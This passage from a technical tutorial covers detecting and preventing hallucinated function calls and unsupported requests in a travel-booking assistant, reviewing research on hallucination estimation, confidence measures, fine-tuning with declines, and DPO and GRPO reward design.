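Suppose that, given the examples, there is an 80% probability that the correct response to refund requests is a call and a 20% probability that it is a decline, and the model responds in the same proportions. A response is a hallucination if it breaks the correct rule, so the posterior hallucination rate is $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 32\%$. If more answered examples shift the probabilities to 99% and 1%, the posterior rate falls to about 2%. But if the assistant should in fact decline, the model is settling on the wrong rule, and its true hallucination rate has risen from 80% to 99%.

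A language model can't list the rules it is considering. Jesson and colleagues get around this with a theorem by Doob, which implies that seeing endless examples from a rule is as good as knowing the rule. The model continues the list of examples itself, and the longer list takes the place of the rule. The procedure needs only sampled text and the probabilities of the responses:

1. Starting from the $n$ real examples, the model writes new request-and-response pairs until the list has $N$.
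2. With the extended list in the prompt, the model responds to the actual request $K$ times. The software records the log probability of each response and takes the $\epsilon$-quantile as a cutoff.
3. With only the real examples in the prompt, the model responds another $K$ times. The software calculates how probable each response would be under the extended list and counts the share below the cutoff.
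4. The software repeats all this for $M$ extended lists and averages the shares.

Jesson and colleagues first tested the estimate where they knew the true rule. They trained a transformer on curves generated by random neural networks, then compared estimated and true rates on 200 new curves. Both rates fell as the number of examples grew. They matched closely when there were few examples, but the estimate tended to be too low when there were more. In a separate test on linear and cubic functions, where the exact posterior rate is easy to calculate, the estimates were close to that rate. This suggests most of the gap comes from the difference between the posterior and true rates, rather than from errors in the sampling procedure.

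They then tested the estimate with Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B, open models from 2023 and 2024, on six labelling tasks with 2 to 32 examples. The true rule is unknown for these tasks, so they compared the estimate with the error rate, setting $\epsilon$ to 0.75 so that only very probable responses counted as correct. For Llama-2, the estimate followed the error rate on film-review sentiment, subjectivity and news topics. It did not follow it on medical question pairs and two tests of whether one sentence follows from another, where the model did little better than guessing. For Gemma-2, the estimate failed to follow the error rate on only one of the six tasks.

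On the sentiment task, Llama-2's estimates differed from the error rate by 4 percentage points on average and explained about 70% of its variation. Doubling both $M$ and $K$ raised that to 76% without reducing the average difference. These are good results for a method that needs no labelled test set. However, none of the tasks included unsupported requests, so the experiments didn't test whether the rate would rise for one, such as a request for a refund.

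The method makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the examples behave like independent draws from one hidden rule, so that their order doesn't matter. This fails when a builder picks six tidy examples. The second is that the model's predictions are close to those of an ideal reasoner who knows how such tasks are distributed, which fails when the model can't do the task.

How well the estimate works far from the examples depends on whether the task is familiar. In the curve experiment, with two examples at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, the estimated and true rates both dipped at those points and were higher elsewhere, so the estimate was correctly higher where the examples gave little guidance. Jesson and colleagues also describe a transformer that kept hallucinating, even with many examples, when given data from a kind of function it hadn't trained on. They say the estimate isn't designed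 to capture this kind of error.

The refund request has features of both cases. A current model surely knows what a refund is, but its uncertainty about what the assistant should do might show up in the estimate. However, when the model extends a list of six answered requests, it will probably write more answered requests, which would make a wrong call look more normal. Adding declined examples to the prompt should make the extended lists more realistic, though nobody appears to have tested this. A follow-up by Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei, *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (2024), uses a similar procedure to test whether a model can do an in-context task at all. The procedure distinguished tasks the same two models could do from tasks they couldn't, but it evaluates the task as a whole rather than a single request.

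The procedure requires a lot of computation. In the language experiments, which used ten lists of five new pairs each and $K = 50$, one request required 50 generated pairs and 1,000 sampled responses. Responses are short when the labels are single words, but function calls are longer. The procedure is better suited to comparing prompts during development than to checking live traffic.

### Confidence measured inside the model

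Repeated sampling is unnecessary if a single answer contains signs of uncertainty. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues treat each step of writing as classification, with every token in the vocabulary as a class. They compare a hallucination to the forced choice a classifier makes when it is given an unknown kind of object and has to assign it to a known class.

Before each token, the model computes a vector $z$ and gives each token $v$ the score $w_v^\top z + b_v$, where $w_v$ and $b_v$ are fixed weights. One of their two measures, NCI, checks how closely $z$ aligns with the weights of the top-scoring token. The other, fDBD, estimates how far $z$ would have to move before a different token $c$ overtook the leader $\hat{c}$:

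$$\tilde{D}(z, c) = \frac{\left|(w_{\hat{c}} - w_c)^\top z + (b_{\hat{c}} - b_c)\right|}{\lVert w_{\hat{c}} - w_c \rVert}$$

If $z = (2, 1)$, the two tokens have weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and there are no biases, the scores are 2 and 1, and the distance is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. The method adjusts this distance for the length of $z$, averages it over the most likely alternatives, and then averages the result over the whole answer. A short distance suggests a hallucination.

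The table gives the AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones on common-sense questions (CSQA) and school maths problems (GSM8K). Perplexity uses the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, and semantic entropy here uses three samples.

| Measure | Llama-3.2-3B, CSQA | Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | Qwen-2.5-7B, CSQA | Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.619 | 0.715 |
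| Semantic entropy | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.591 | 0.668 |
| NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| fDBD | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.725 | 0.772 |

Both measures added only 2% to the time per token. Semantic entropy did worst, partly because correct answers to a reasoning problem can use different steps and because three samples provide little data for estimating it. Even with the best AUROC, a wrong answer looks more certain than a correct one in more than a fifth of random pairs.

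These results may not carry over to function calls. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues say that the advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long, and function calls are short. Much of a call is also brackets and argument names that the model writes with near certainty, so an average over the whole call could hide uncertainty about which function to call. A builder with access to the model's internal vectors could score only the function name. Like semantic entropy, the method would still miss a wrong booking that the model made with high confidence.

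### Changing how the model writes the answer

Contrastive decoding with abstention works during generation. The method, from *When to Speak, When to Abstain*, runs the same model on three prompts at once. One contains only the question, one adds a passage that may hold the answer, and one adds an instruction to abstain when the answer isn't known. At each step, the software combines the three sets of token scores:

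$$d = w^p d^p + w^c d^c + (1 - w^p - w^c)\, d^a$$

Here $d^p$ comes from the question alone, $d^c$ from the question with the passage, and $d^a$ from the prompt about abstaining. The weights $w^p$ and $w^c$ depend on how much the real question or passage reduces the model's uncertainty compared with a blank placeholder. (The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would reward greater uncertainty, so it is presumably a misprint.)

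Suppose the question alone reduces the uncertainty by 10% and a useful passage reduces it by 80%. The method's formula gives the question a weight of 0.01 and the passage a weight of 0.71, leaving 0.28 for the abstaining prompt. If the passage is irrelevant and reduces the uncertainty by only 10%, the question and the passage each get 0.05, and the abstaining prompt gets 0.90.

On three sets of questions, the method beat a plain instruction to abstain when used with Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024. The F1 score rose by 12 to 13 points for answering and by 3 to 8 points for abstaining. Most of the benefit therefore came from answering more questions correctly. But with Llama-2 7B, the F1 score for abstaining fell from 49% to 42% on one of the three sets.

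The method takes about twice as much computation as ordinary generation and needs access to the token scores at every step. It has been shown to work only on questions with short answers. In a travel assistant, the function descriptions could replace the passage, but "Cancel my flight to Rome on 9 June" might then lead the model to assign a very high probability to `book_flight`, leaving little weight for abstaining.

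### Errors after a successful call

A correct tool call can still lead to a false reply. In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov and colleagues had four open models, most of them small, write replies to users after a tool returned a result. Other models judged the 9,163 replies and marked 2,155 of them, almost a quarter, as hallucinated. About a third of those left out information the user needed, 30% added unsupported content, 23% mentioned an action that no available tool could perform, and 14% contradicted the tool's result.

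Detecting offers of impossible actions takes specialised training. GPT-4o, without examples, had an F1 score of 0.59 on this category. A Qwen model with 2 billion parameters scored 0.57 after training on a general collection of hallucinations, and 0.95 after training on *ToolHACE* itself. The 0.95 score probably overstates performance on live traffic, because the researchers used the same editing procedures to create many of the errors in the training and test data. At one stage, 99% of the replies with impossible offers ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like". The researchers reworded those sentences and added legitimate offers to the correct replies, so that the phrase alone wouldn't identify an impossible offer.

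A detector like this adds a model call to each reply. The travel assistant can avoid most of these errors without the extra call by inserting the booking system's response into a fixed sentence, such as "Your flight to Lisbon is now on 4 May." A system that has to summarise long results in free text needs a detector more.

### Choosing the reply

When the assistant can't run a call, it still has to write a useful reply. "I can't help with that" doesn't tell the traveller whether rephrasing would help, and *When to Speak, When to Abstain* acknowledges that abstaining without an explanation isn't user-friendly. A better reply names the request it can't handle and says what the assistant can do: "I can't arrange refunds. I can book flights, change your travel date, and take baggage or seat fees. For refunds, please contact our service desk." Fixed text is safest, because a model writing freely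 could promise that the service desk will approve the refund.

A clarifying question is better when the assistant supports at least one plausible reading of the request. For "I can't fly on 3 May after all", the assistant can ask, "Would you like to move to another date, or is it something else?" Without "something else", the question would offer only supported options, as a grammar without `decline` does, and a traveller who wanted to cancel might pick a new date.

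Whether the assistant should ask before acting depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a wrong call is ten times as bad as an unnecessary question, and the question would settle the matter, the assistant should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure. For payments and new bookings, it may be worth asking every time. "Shall I book a new flight to Rome on 9 June?" would stop the consistently wrong call that passed every automatic check, because the traveller knows they wanted to cancel. The drawback is that everyone whose call was right has to answer an extra message.

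Some requests should go to a person. Refund requests are good candidates because they involve money and the airline presumably offers refunds, just not through the assistant. Conversations in which the assistant has already declined twice are also good candidates. The person should receive the original message and any details collected so far, so the traveller doesn't have to start again. Harmless questions, such as what to pack for Lisbon in May, can go to a general model. That model should have no access to the booking functions, and its instructions should say that it can't see or change bookings. Otherwise it may invent a refund confirmation, which the rest of the system was built to prevent.

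### The three requests from start to finish

The trace below uses the earlier detector scores with a threshold of 0.60. Flagged requests go to the yes-or-no question before the main prompt.

| Step | "Can I go a day later?" | "Refund my cancelled flight" | "Show my last bank statement" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 0.52: flags | 0.78: passes | 0.31: flags |
| Yes-or-no question | yes | skipped | no |
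| Main prompt | `change_flight(date="4 May")` | `decline()` or a wrong call | skipped |
| Output check | passes | catches some wrong calls | skipped |
| Reply | confirms the new date | declines and gives the refund contact | declines and lists what it can do |

The refund request is the hardest to catch because the detector lets it through, leaving only the prompt and the output check. If the model writes `refund_flight`, validation stops the call. If it writes `change_flight(date="10 May")`, only asking the user to confirm will stop it. A builder who finds many such calls could ask the yes-or-no question about every request, but this would add a model call and some more false declines.

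### Learning from the logs

To trace an error later, the builder needs the application to record the request, the examples in the prompt, the detector's score, the model's raw output, the result of each check and the final reply. The raw output matters because a builder who saw only the final reply would find a polite decline and miss the `refund_flight` call behind it. These records contain personal data, so the builder also needs a policy on who can read them and for how long.

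Errors that fail a check are the easiest to find, but the system has already caught them. Travellers' next actions can reveal errors it missed. Someone who rephrases a message after a decline may have made a supported request, and someone who reverses a date change within minutes probably didn't ask for it. Staff should also read a random sample of the unflagged answers. If 10% of these are bad, a sample of 200 will give that rate to within about 4 percentage points.

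Each kind of failure calls for a different correction.

| Failure in the log | Correction |
|---|---|
| The assistant declined a supported request | Add it as an answered example |
| The assistant answered an unsupported request | Add it as a declined example, or tighten a function's arguments |
| The model guessed a missing detail | Add an example that uses `ask` |
| Many travellers want the same unsupported thing | Consider building the function |

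Invented names are useful for the last row. If `refund_flight` turns up 40 times in a week, that is evidence of demand for a refund function. Once the airline builds one, the examples that decline refunds become wrong. The builder has to remove them from the prompt and the example store, relabel the refund requests in the test set, and set the detector's threshold again. Otherwise, the assistant may keep declining refunds that it can now arrange.

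Logged requests that don't become examples can refresh the final test set.

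## Supervised fine-tuning on requests to decline

In supervised fine-tuning, the builder supplies the correct response to each training request. For the travel assistant, the training data would include refund requests whose correct response is `decline()`. Fine-tuning takes more work than editing a prompt and is harder to correct afterwards, so it makes sense only when the builder has tried a better prompt and a detector but still sees the same kind of error in the logs.

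The assistant also needs enough traffic for the training to be worthwhile. Suppose 15% of requests are unsupported and training raises the share of these that the assistant declines from 40% to 70%. An assistant that gets 5,000 requests a day would wrongly answer 225 fewer of them each day, while one that gets 20 would wrongly answer about one fewer.

### One model for many assistants

Arora and colleagues argue that fine-tuning is impractical for a company that runs hundreds of assistants, because the company would have to train and host a separate language model for each. Their two-step method therefore does not change the model's weights.

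One option is to train a small adapter for each assistant. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$, which is scaled by a constant and added to $W$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, $B$ could be 4,096 by 64 and $A$ 64 by 4,096. The adapter then has about 524,000 weights, 3% of the 16.8 million in $W$. Many assistants can share one copy of the model and load their own adapters. This helps more with hosting than with maintenance, because someone still has to train, test and update hundreds of adapters.

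The other approach is to train one model that reads each assistant's limits from the prompt. Zaera and colleagues fine-tuned a model on prompts that described the intents of *HINT3*'s supplement chatbot. It did about as well on the mattress and gaming chatbots as models trained on those chatbots' descriptions. They conclude that a company can change the list of intents without retraining. The test covered only three chatbots, but the result is encouraging for anyone who expects to add functions later.

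### Removing the right answer

A model can learn to identify the limits from the prompt only if the training prompts contain them. Each training prompt should therefore have the same layout as a live prompt, with the instruction, function descriptions and in-context examples. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) takes a similar approach for systems that answer from retrieved documents. It keeps the documents in the training prompt and sets the target to a correct answer or a refusal, depending on whether the model can answer.

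Zaera and colleagues' recipe needs no real unsupported requests. It turns each supported request into two training items:

1. The prompt lists the three intents that a small classifier considers most likely, and the target is the correct intent.
2. The prompt lists three random intents, excluding the correct one, and the target is "out of scope".

They trained a LoRA adapter for Llama 3.1 8B on about 420 items, using five requests for each of their company's 42 intents. They shuffled the order of the three intents in each pass through the data so the model couldn't learn to choose an intent by its position.

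For the travel assistant, the two items might look like this:

```
Functions: book_flight, change_flight, pay_fee, ask, decline
Examples:  two each for book_flight, change_flight and pay_fee
Request:   Take the money for my suitcase
Target:    pay_fee(type="baggage")

Functions: book_flight, change_flight, book_hotel, ask, decline
Examples:  two each for book_flight, change_flight and book_hotel
Request:   Take the money for my suitcase
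Target:    decline()
```

The second item includes `book_hotel`, a function taken from another assistant. Without it, every list with a missing function would be shorter, and the model could learn to decline whenever the list is short. The examples of `pay_fee` must also be removed, because they would show calls to a function that the prompt no longer lists.

Borrowed functions also let the builder reverse the usual answer to a request. Some items can include `refund_flight` in the prompt and use a call to it as the target for "Refund my cancelled flight". Other items leave the function out and use a decline as the target. The model then can't decide from the word "refund" alone, as with the paired examples in the prompt.

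The recipe must leave no function that can serve the request, but it may leave one when two functions overlap. The correct intent must also appear in the first item's list. The published algorithm doesn't check this, so a classifier mistake would produce an item that teaches the model to name an unlisted intent. Random alternatives are also easier to reject than the classifier's three best guesses, which the model will see in use. A builder could instead take the four most likely intents and remove the correct one, though Zaera and colleagues didn't test this.

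Fine-tuning raised recall on unsupported requests from 40.3% to 69.8% on data from the researchers' company, with every request sent to the language model. Precision stayed at about 51%. Accuracy on supported requests also changed.

| Data | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 76.8% | 85.6% |
| Supplements | 81.7% | 81.5% |
| Mattresses | 80.6% | 74.3% |
| Gaming | 59.9% | 54.7% |

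Learning to decline can't account for all of the gain on the company's data, because half of the training items taught the model to choose the company's own intents. Zaera and colleagues suggest that accuracy is more likely to fall where the first classifier is weak, as on the gaming chatbot, but this seems to be only part of the explanation. If the classifier leaves the correct intent off the list, the language model can't choose it, with or without training. The extra errors must therefore come mostly from requests whose correct intent was on the list, and some of these errors are probably false declines.

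### How many declines to include

In *Hammer*, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) applied label removal to function calls. They took 7,500 items from a training set of 60,000, deleted the correct function from each item's list of available functions and changed the target to an empty list of calls. To choose the proportion of these items, they trained a small Qwen model on 10,000 items and varied the share. As the share rose, the model got better at making no call when no function fitted and worse at ordinary calls. The overall score was highest at about 10%, compared with the 50% used in Zaera and colleagues' recipe.

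Lin and colleagues say the 10% figure may not suit other models or data, and it depends on how BFCL, the benchmark they used, weights the two skills. The extra items also don't guarantee a good result. Their 7-billion-parameter model passed 72.9% of BFCL's irrelevance items in September 2024. An xLAM model of the same size, which other developers had trained on the original 60,000 items, passed 79.8%. The two started from different base models, so the comparison doesn't show that the added items lowered the score. A builder could try 10%, 25% and 50% and compare recall and false declines on the development set.

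Lin and colleagues also replaced function and argument names with random strings during training and changed the targets to match. In the travel assistant, `pay_fee` might become `xq7_lm` in one item and `b2_rrt` in another, while its description stays the same. The model then has to work out what the function does from its description. Random names should also reduce a risk of using borrowed functions: a model trained to write `refund_flight` may later write it when the function isn't available.

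In tests with a small model, masking names in a larger share of the items slowed learning on the benchmark used for training but improved results on a different one. *ToolPRM* (2025), which trains a model to guide the writing of function calls, masks names in only part of its data. Masking raised its average score on four kinds of BFCL task slightly, from 84.9% to 85.6%, but none of those tasks tests declining.

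### Training on what the model doesn't know

Most early research on this kind of training concerned questions the model couldn't answer. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a pretrained model every question in a training set and compared its replies with the correct answers. They then trained the model on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where its own reply had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. In a second version, they sorted the questions without using the correct answers, by asking each question ten times and marking the half with the most varied replies as unsure.

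The R-Tuning paper reports average precision, which is high when a model's confident answers are more often right than its doubtful ones. On exam questions from subjects covered in training, LLaMA-13B scored 68.9 with R-Tuning and 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. The benefit was less consistent on new subjects. In one test of factual questions, LLaMA-7B scored 74.6 with R-Tuning and 78.1 without it.

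LLaMA-13B refused 95.9% of a set of questions with false premises after R-Tuning and 6.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. All of these questions called for a refusal, so the test couldn't show whether the models also declined questions they should have answered. These models date from 2023. R-Tuning teaches a model the limits of its own knowledge, not those of the system it works in, so the procedure might mark the refund request as "sure".

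Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offered an explanation for why such training works. When a model doesn't know the answers to some training questions, it can still reduce its training error by learning which answers are common among them. It settles on a single "blind guess", the distribution $P$ that minimises the total loss over the unfamiliar items:

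$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the target for item $i$. In ordinary supervised training, this is simply how often each target occurs among the unfamiliar items. The model then gives the same guess to unfamiliar questions in use.

They tested this by training Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. Half of the unfamiliar questions had the answer B and half had C, while the familiar ones used all four letters equally. As new questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C.

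Another experiment changed the targets of unfamiliar trivia questions to "I don't know", and the model gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" targets were put on random questions instead, the model's replies no longer depended on familiarity.

This suggests a way to cause false declines by accident. If nearly all the strangely worded requests in the training data end in `decline()`, the model may learn to decline strange wording and reject "Can I go a day later?". This is an extrapolation, because Kang and colleagues defined an unfamiliar question as one that the pretrained model tended to get wrong, not one with unusual wording. The builder can easily guard against this problem by including plenty of casual and incomplete-sounding requests that end in a call.

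### New facts in the training data

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at using facts it had already learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) trained PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on factual questions. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced it across ten different prompts, each with four worked examples. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and it made more mistakes on other questions as it learned the unknown facts. When half of the training facts were unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes through the data.

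They then replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the retrained model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, that is about 36 correct answers and 22 wrong ones, compared with 43 and 57 before, so the change removed about 35 wrong answers and 7 correct ones. Accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8% with longer training.

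In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same damage in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, but their experiments suggest a different cause. The smallest Qwen model's accuracy on facts it had known fell by about 15 points as it learned new ones, but stayed stable when the training data held only known facts. When they trained models on invented facts about places, names that sounded like real places caused a lot of forgetting, while random identifiers caused almost none, even with a million new facts. If the main problem were a learned habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds of name should have done similar harm. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mostly interfere with similar ones already stored.

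Two remedies reduced the loss of accuracy on old facts. Training only the attention weights left accuracy at 93%, compared with 78% after ordinary fine-tuning, because the model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts. Self-distillation penalizes the model when its output probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy. It reduced the loss to about 2 points and still let the model learn new facts.

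The travel assistant doesn't need to memorise facts, so attention-only training looks suitable, but Kaplan and colleagues didn't test it on declining. Fares, fees and airport rules should go in the prompt, where the builder can correct them without retraining.

### Finding what the training broke

False declines are the most likely damage. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that training in the style of R-Tuning, with "I don't know" replacing the answers, cut accuracy on one set of trivia questions from 45.1% to 28.6%. The paper gives two causes. Very similar questions can have opposite targets because the model happened to get one right and the other wrong. The model can also learn to answer a question during training while the target for that question is still "I don't know". After light training on material it knew well,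 Llama 3 8B improved on 69% of the exam questions it had done badly on.

The proposed remedy removes questions on which the model is improving and favours those it more clearly knows or doesn't know. It reduced wrong answers in seven of eight comparisons with the simpler method, but it also reduced correct answers in seven of the eight. On exam questions, Llama 3 8B went from 63.9% correct and 21.6% wrong to 53.3% correct and 9.6% wrong. The share it refused rose from about 15% to 37%, so the remedy does not seem to cure over-refusal. In both methods, four out of five training items ended in a refusal, which alone may have made the models too cautious.

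Label removal deliberately creates the first kind of conflict, because the same request ends in a call in one item and a decline in another. The function list resolves the conflict, so a builder who left it out of the training prompt would teach the model to decline at random.

Training can also tie declining to particular words. Lin and colleagues tested a related weakness by replacing function and argument names with random strings. A small xLAM model performed much worse, even though the descriptions still contained everything it needed. Their own model's performance fell much less. The builder can run the same test on the travel assistant's functions, and can also put words from declined requests into supported ones.

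The third kind of damage is that the model stops following new examples. It may keep using the functions and format it saw in training, whatever the prompt contains. Changing the examples and checking whether the output also changes can test for this.

| Change to the prompt | Request | Right output | Failure it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | "Can I go a day later?" | `change_flight(date="4 May")` | false decline |
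| none | "Got my refund, now book me to Rome on 9 June" | `book_flight(city="Rome", date="9 June")` | declining because of the word "refund" |
| rename `pay_fee` to `xq7_lm` throughout | "Pay the baggage fee" | `xq7_lm(type="baggage")` | relying on names |
| add `refund_flight(city)` with two examples | "Refund my Lisbon flight" | `refund_flight(city="Lisbon")` | ignoring new examples |

Each row needs a few dozen requests, and the builder should run them on the model before and after training. Comparing the results request by request is more informative than comparing overall rates, because a model that gains ten correct calls and loses ten others has the same accuracy as before. If the trained model fails the last test but the original passes, the training prompts probably varied too little. The first thing to try is a wider mix of functions and output formats.

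## Fine-tuning on preference data and rewards

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model only correct responses. If the trained assistant still answers "Refund my cancelled flight" with a date change, the builder can add that response to the training data and mark it as worse than a decline. Two responses to the same request, with one marked as better, form a preference pair. Alternatively, the model can write its own responses during training while a program gives each one a score, called a reward. Both methods can discourage a particular wrong output, but they can also make the model decline too often.

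### Pairs for the travel assistant

The running requests give three pairs.

| Request | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I go a day later?" | `change_flight(date="4 May")` | `decline()` |
| "Refund my cancelled flight" | `decline()` | `refund_flight(city="Lisbon")` |
| "Show my last bank statement" | `decline()` | `show_statement(month="April")` |

As in supervised training, each pair comes with the full live prompt.

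A model trained on only the refund and bank statement pairs could satisfy both by making `decline()` more probable after every request, because no pair would penalize declining the date change. A model trained on only the date change pair could satisfy it by never declining. With both kinds of pair in the data, the model has to use the request and the function list to decide when to decline.

The choice of rejected response also matters. In the table, both rejected calls have invented names. A model trained on many such pairs might learn to avoid invented names but still write `change_flight(date="10 May")` when asked for a refund. This error is worse than an invented name because the call passes validation. In some pairs, the rejected response should therefore be a call that uses a real function for the wrong purpose. In others, where a traveller writes only "Change my flight", the preferred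 response can be `ask(detail="date")` and the rejected one a call with a guessed date.

### The DPO loss and a worked case

The older way to use preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The builder trains a separate reward model to score responses, then trains the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from a reference copy of itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. For one pair, the loss is

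$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the whole prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model in training gives response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. Their ratio shows how much training has changed the response's probability. The implicit reward $r$ is the logarithm of that ratio multiplied by a constant $\beta$, and it is positive if the response has become more probable. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the difference between the two rewards into a probability that $y_w$ is the better response. The loss is small when that probability is close to 1. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller change in the model lowers the loss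 by the same amount, so the model tends to stay closer to the reference.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) explains that the formula follows from the RLHF objective. Under that objective, the best model gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses share the prompt, so this term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The loss printed in the paper omits the logarithms and the minus sign.

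Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that, in the refund pair, the preferred response is a polite decline of a dozen words and the rejected response is an invented call. Training changes the log-probabilities of the two responses as follows.

| Response | Before | After | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | −20 | −15 | +5 | +0.5 |
| Invented call | −5 | −10 | −5 | −0.5 |

Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both rewards are zero and the loss is $-\ln \sigma(0) = 0.693$. After training, the rewards differ by 1 and the loss is $-\ln \sigma(1) = 0.313$. The invented call was about 3.3 million times as probable as the decline before training and is $e^5 \approx 148$ times as probable afterwards. The model is therefore still more likely to write the invented call, even though the loss has more than halved.

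The two responses would become equally probable when the rewards differed by 1.5, at a loss of 0.201. A pair that started at −6 and −5 would become equally probable at a loss of 0.644. A builder therefore can't infer the model's behaviour from the average loss. The pair also has less influence as training continues, because the gradient with respect to the reward difference shrinks from 0.5 to 0.27 in this example.

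The loss also depends only on the two responses in the pair. The invented call started with a log-probability of −5, which is a probability of 0.7%, so other responses, perhaps calls to `change_flight`, already had more than 99% of the probability. Even the preferred response can become less probable. If the log-probability of the decline had gone from −20 to −22 and that of the invented call from −5 to −17, the loss would again be 0.313. The builder therefore has to generate responses to the development set and count the calls and declines.

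### Preference training for function calls

Ross and colleagues tested preference training on two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using reward-aware preference optimisation, a relative of DPO. Each request in their training data had four responses, one for each behaviour in *When2Call*, from calling a tool to admitting that the system can't answer. Only one response was correct, and they paired it with an incorrect one chosen at random.

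This produced 10,500 pairs, and a call was the preferred response in 43% of them. To protect the models' ability to make calls, Ross and colleagues added an equal number of pairs that preferred a correct response with one or more calls to a damaged version. The damaged version lacked a required argument, had a wrong value, or left out one of several calls. About 71% of the combined pairs favoured a call.

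The table compares this training with ordinary tool-use training and with a supervised version that also included *When2Call* data. "Ordinary calls" and "irrelevance" are parts of the BFCL benchmark. The third column gives the share of *When2Call* questions with no available tool where the model still chose a tool call.

| Model and training | *When2Call* F1 | Call with no tool | Ordinary calls | Irrelevance |
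|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, tool use only | 29.7 | 16% | 57.9% | 41.1% |
| 4B, supervised | 48.1 | 4.3% | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| 4B, preference | 51.0 | 1.9% | 54.0% | 77.4% |
| 8B, tool use only | 31.9 | 19% | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| 8B, supervised | 49.4 | 7.0% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| 8B, preference | 52.4 | 1.2% | 62.5% | 78.1% |

At both model sizes, preference training did better than supervised training at making calls and at refraining from them. The F1 scores come from the probabilities the models gave to four prepared responses. When the models wrote their own replies and GPT-4 Turbo classified them, the gap was wider, with preference training scoring 64.3 against supervised training's 48.6 for the smaller model and 66.1 against 57.1 for the larger.

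The advantage may not come entirely from the wrong responses in the data. The preference data also had a different mix of requests and included the damaged calls, and the models were trained on it in an extra stage after their tool-use training. A fairer comparison would give the supervised models the same requests and the same number of stages.

DPO worked less well for Yin and colleagues. They started from the model whose tool hallucination had risen to 90.2% after training to reason before each call. Their preference pairs also covered both missing and available tools. When the necessary tool was missing, the preferred response admitted this and the rejected one made up the tool and its output. When the tool was available, the preferred response used it and the rejected one refused. DPO cut hallucination to 55.8% when the prompt offered no tools, and from 100% to 71.4% when it offered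 an irrelevant one. However, the model's score on its tool-use task fell from 0.45 to 0.34. The original model had scored 0.22 before any of this training, so DPO erased about half of the gain, and hallucination was still higher than in the original model.

The contents of the pairs might explain why Yin and colleagues lost more performance. When a tool was available, their pairs contrasted a good call with a refusal, which teaches a model to make a call but not how to fill in its arguments. Half of Ross and colleagues' pairs contrasted a good call with a slightly wrong one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the starting models were very different, but damaged calls are easy to add. For the travel assistant, a program could change `change_flight(date="4 May")` to `change_flight(date="2 May")` and mark the changed call as worse.

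### Rewards for correct, declined and wrong outputs

A preference pair ranks two responses, while a reward can also reflect how good or bad each one is. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an admission of uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared this with a binary reward that gave −1 for anything but a correct answer.

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several responses to each question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes that response more or less probable. The table shows this calculation for groups of four.

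| Responses in the group | Advantage of correct | Of decline | Of wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 declines, 2 wrong | – | +1 | −1 |
| 1 correct, 2 declines, 1 wrong | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 2 correct, 2 declines | +1 | −1 | – |

Under the three-way reward, a decline always scores 0, but its advantage depends on the model's other responses to the same question. Training therefore makes the model decline more often on questions it keeps getting wrong and less often on questions it can answer. Under the two-way reward, every response to a question the model keeps getting wrong would score −1, so the model would learn nothing from those questions.

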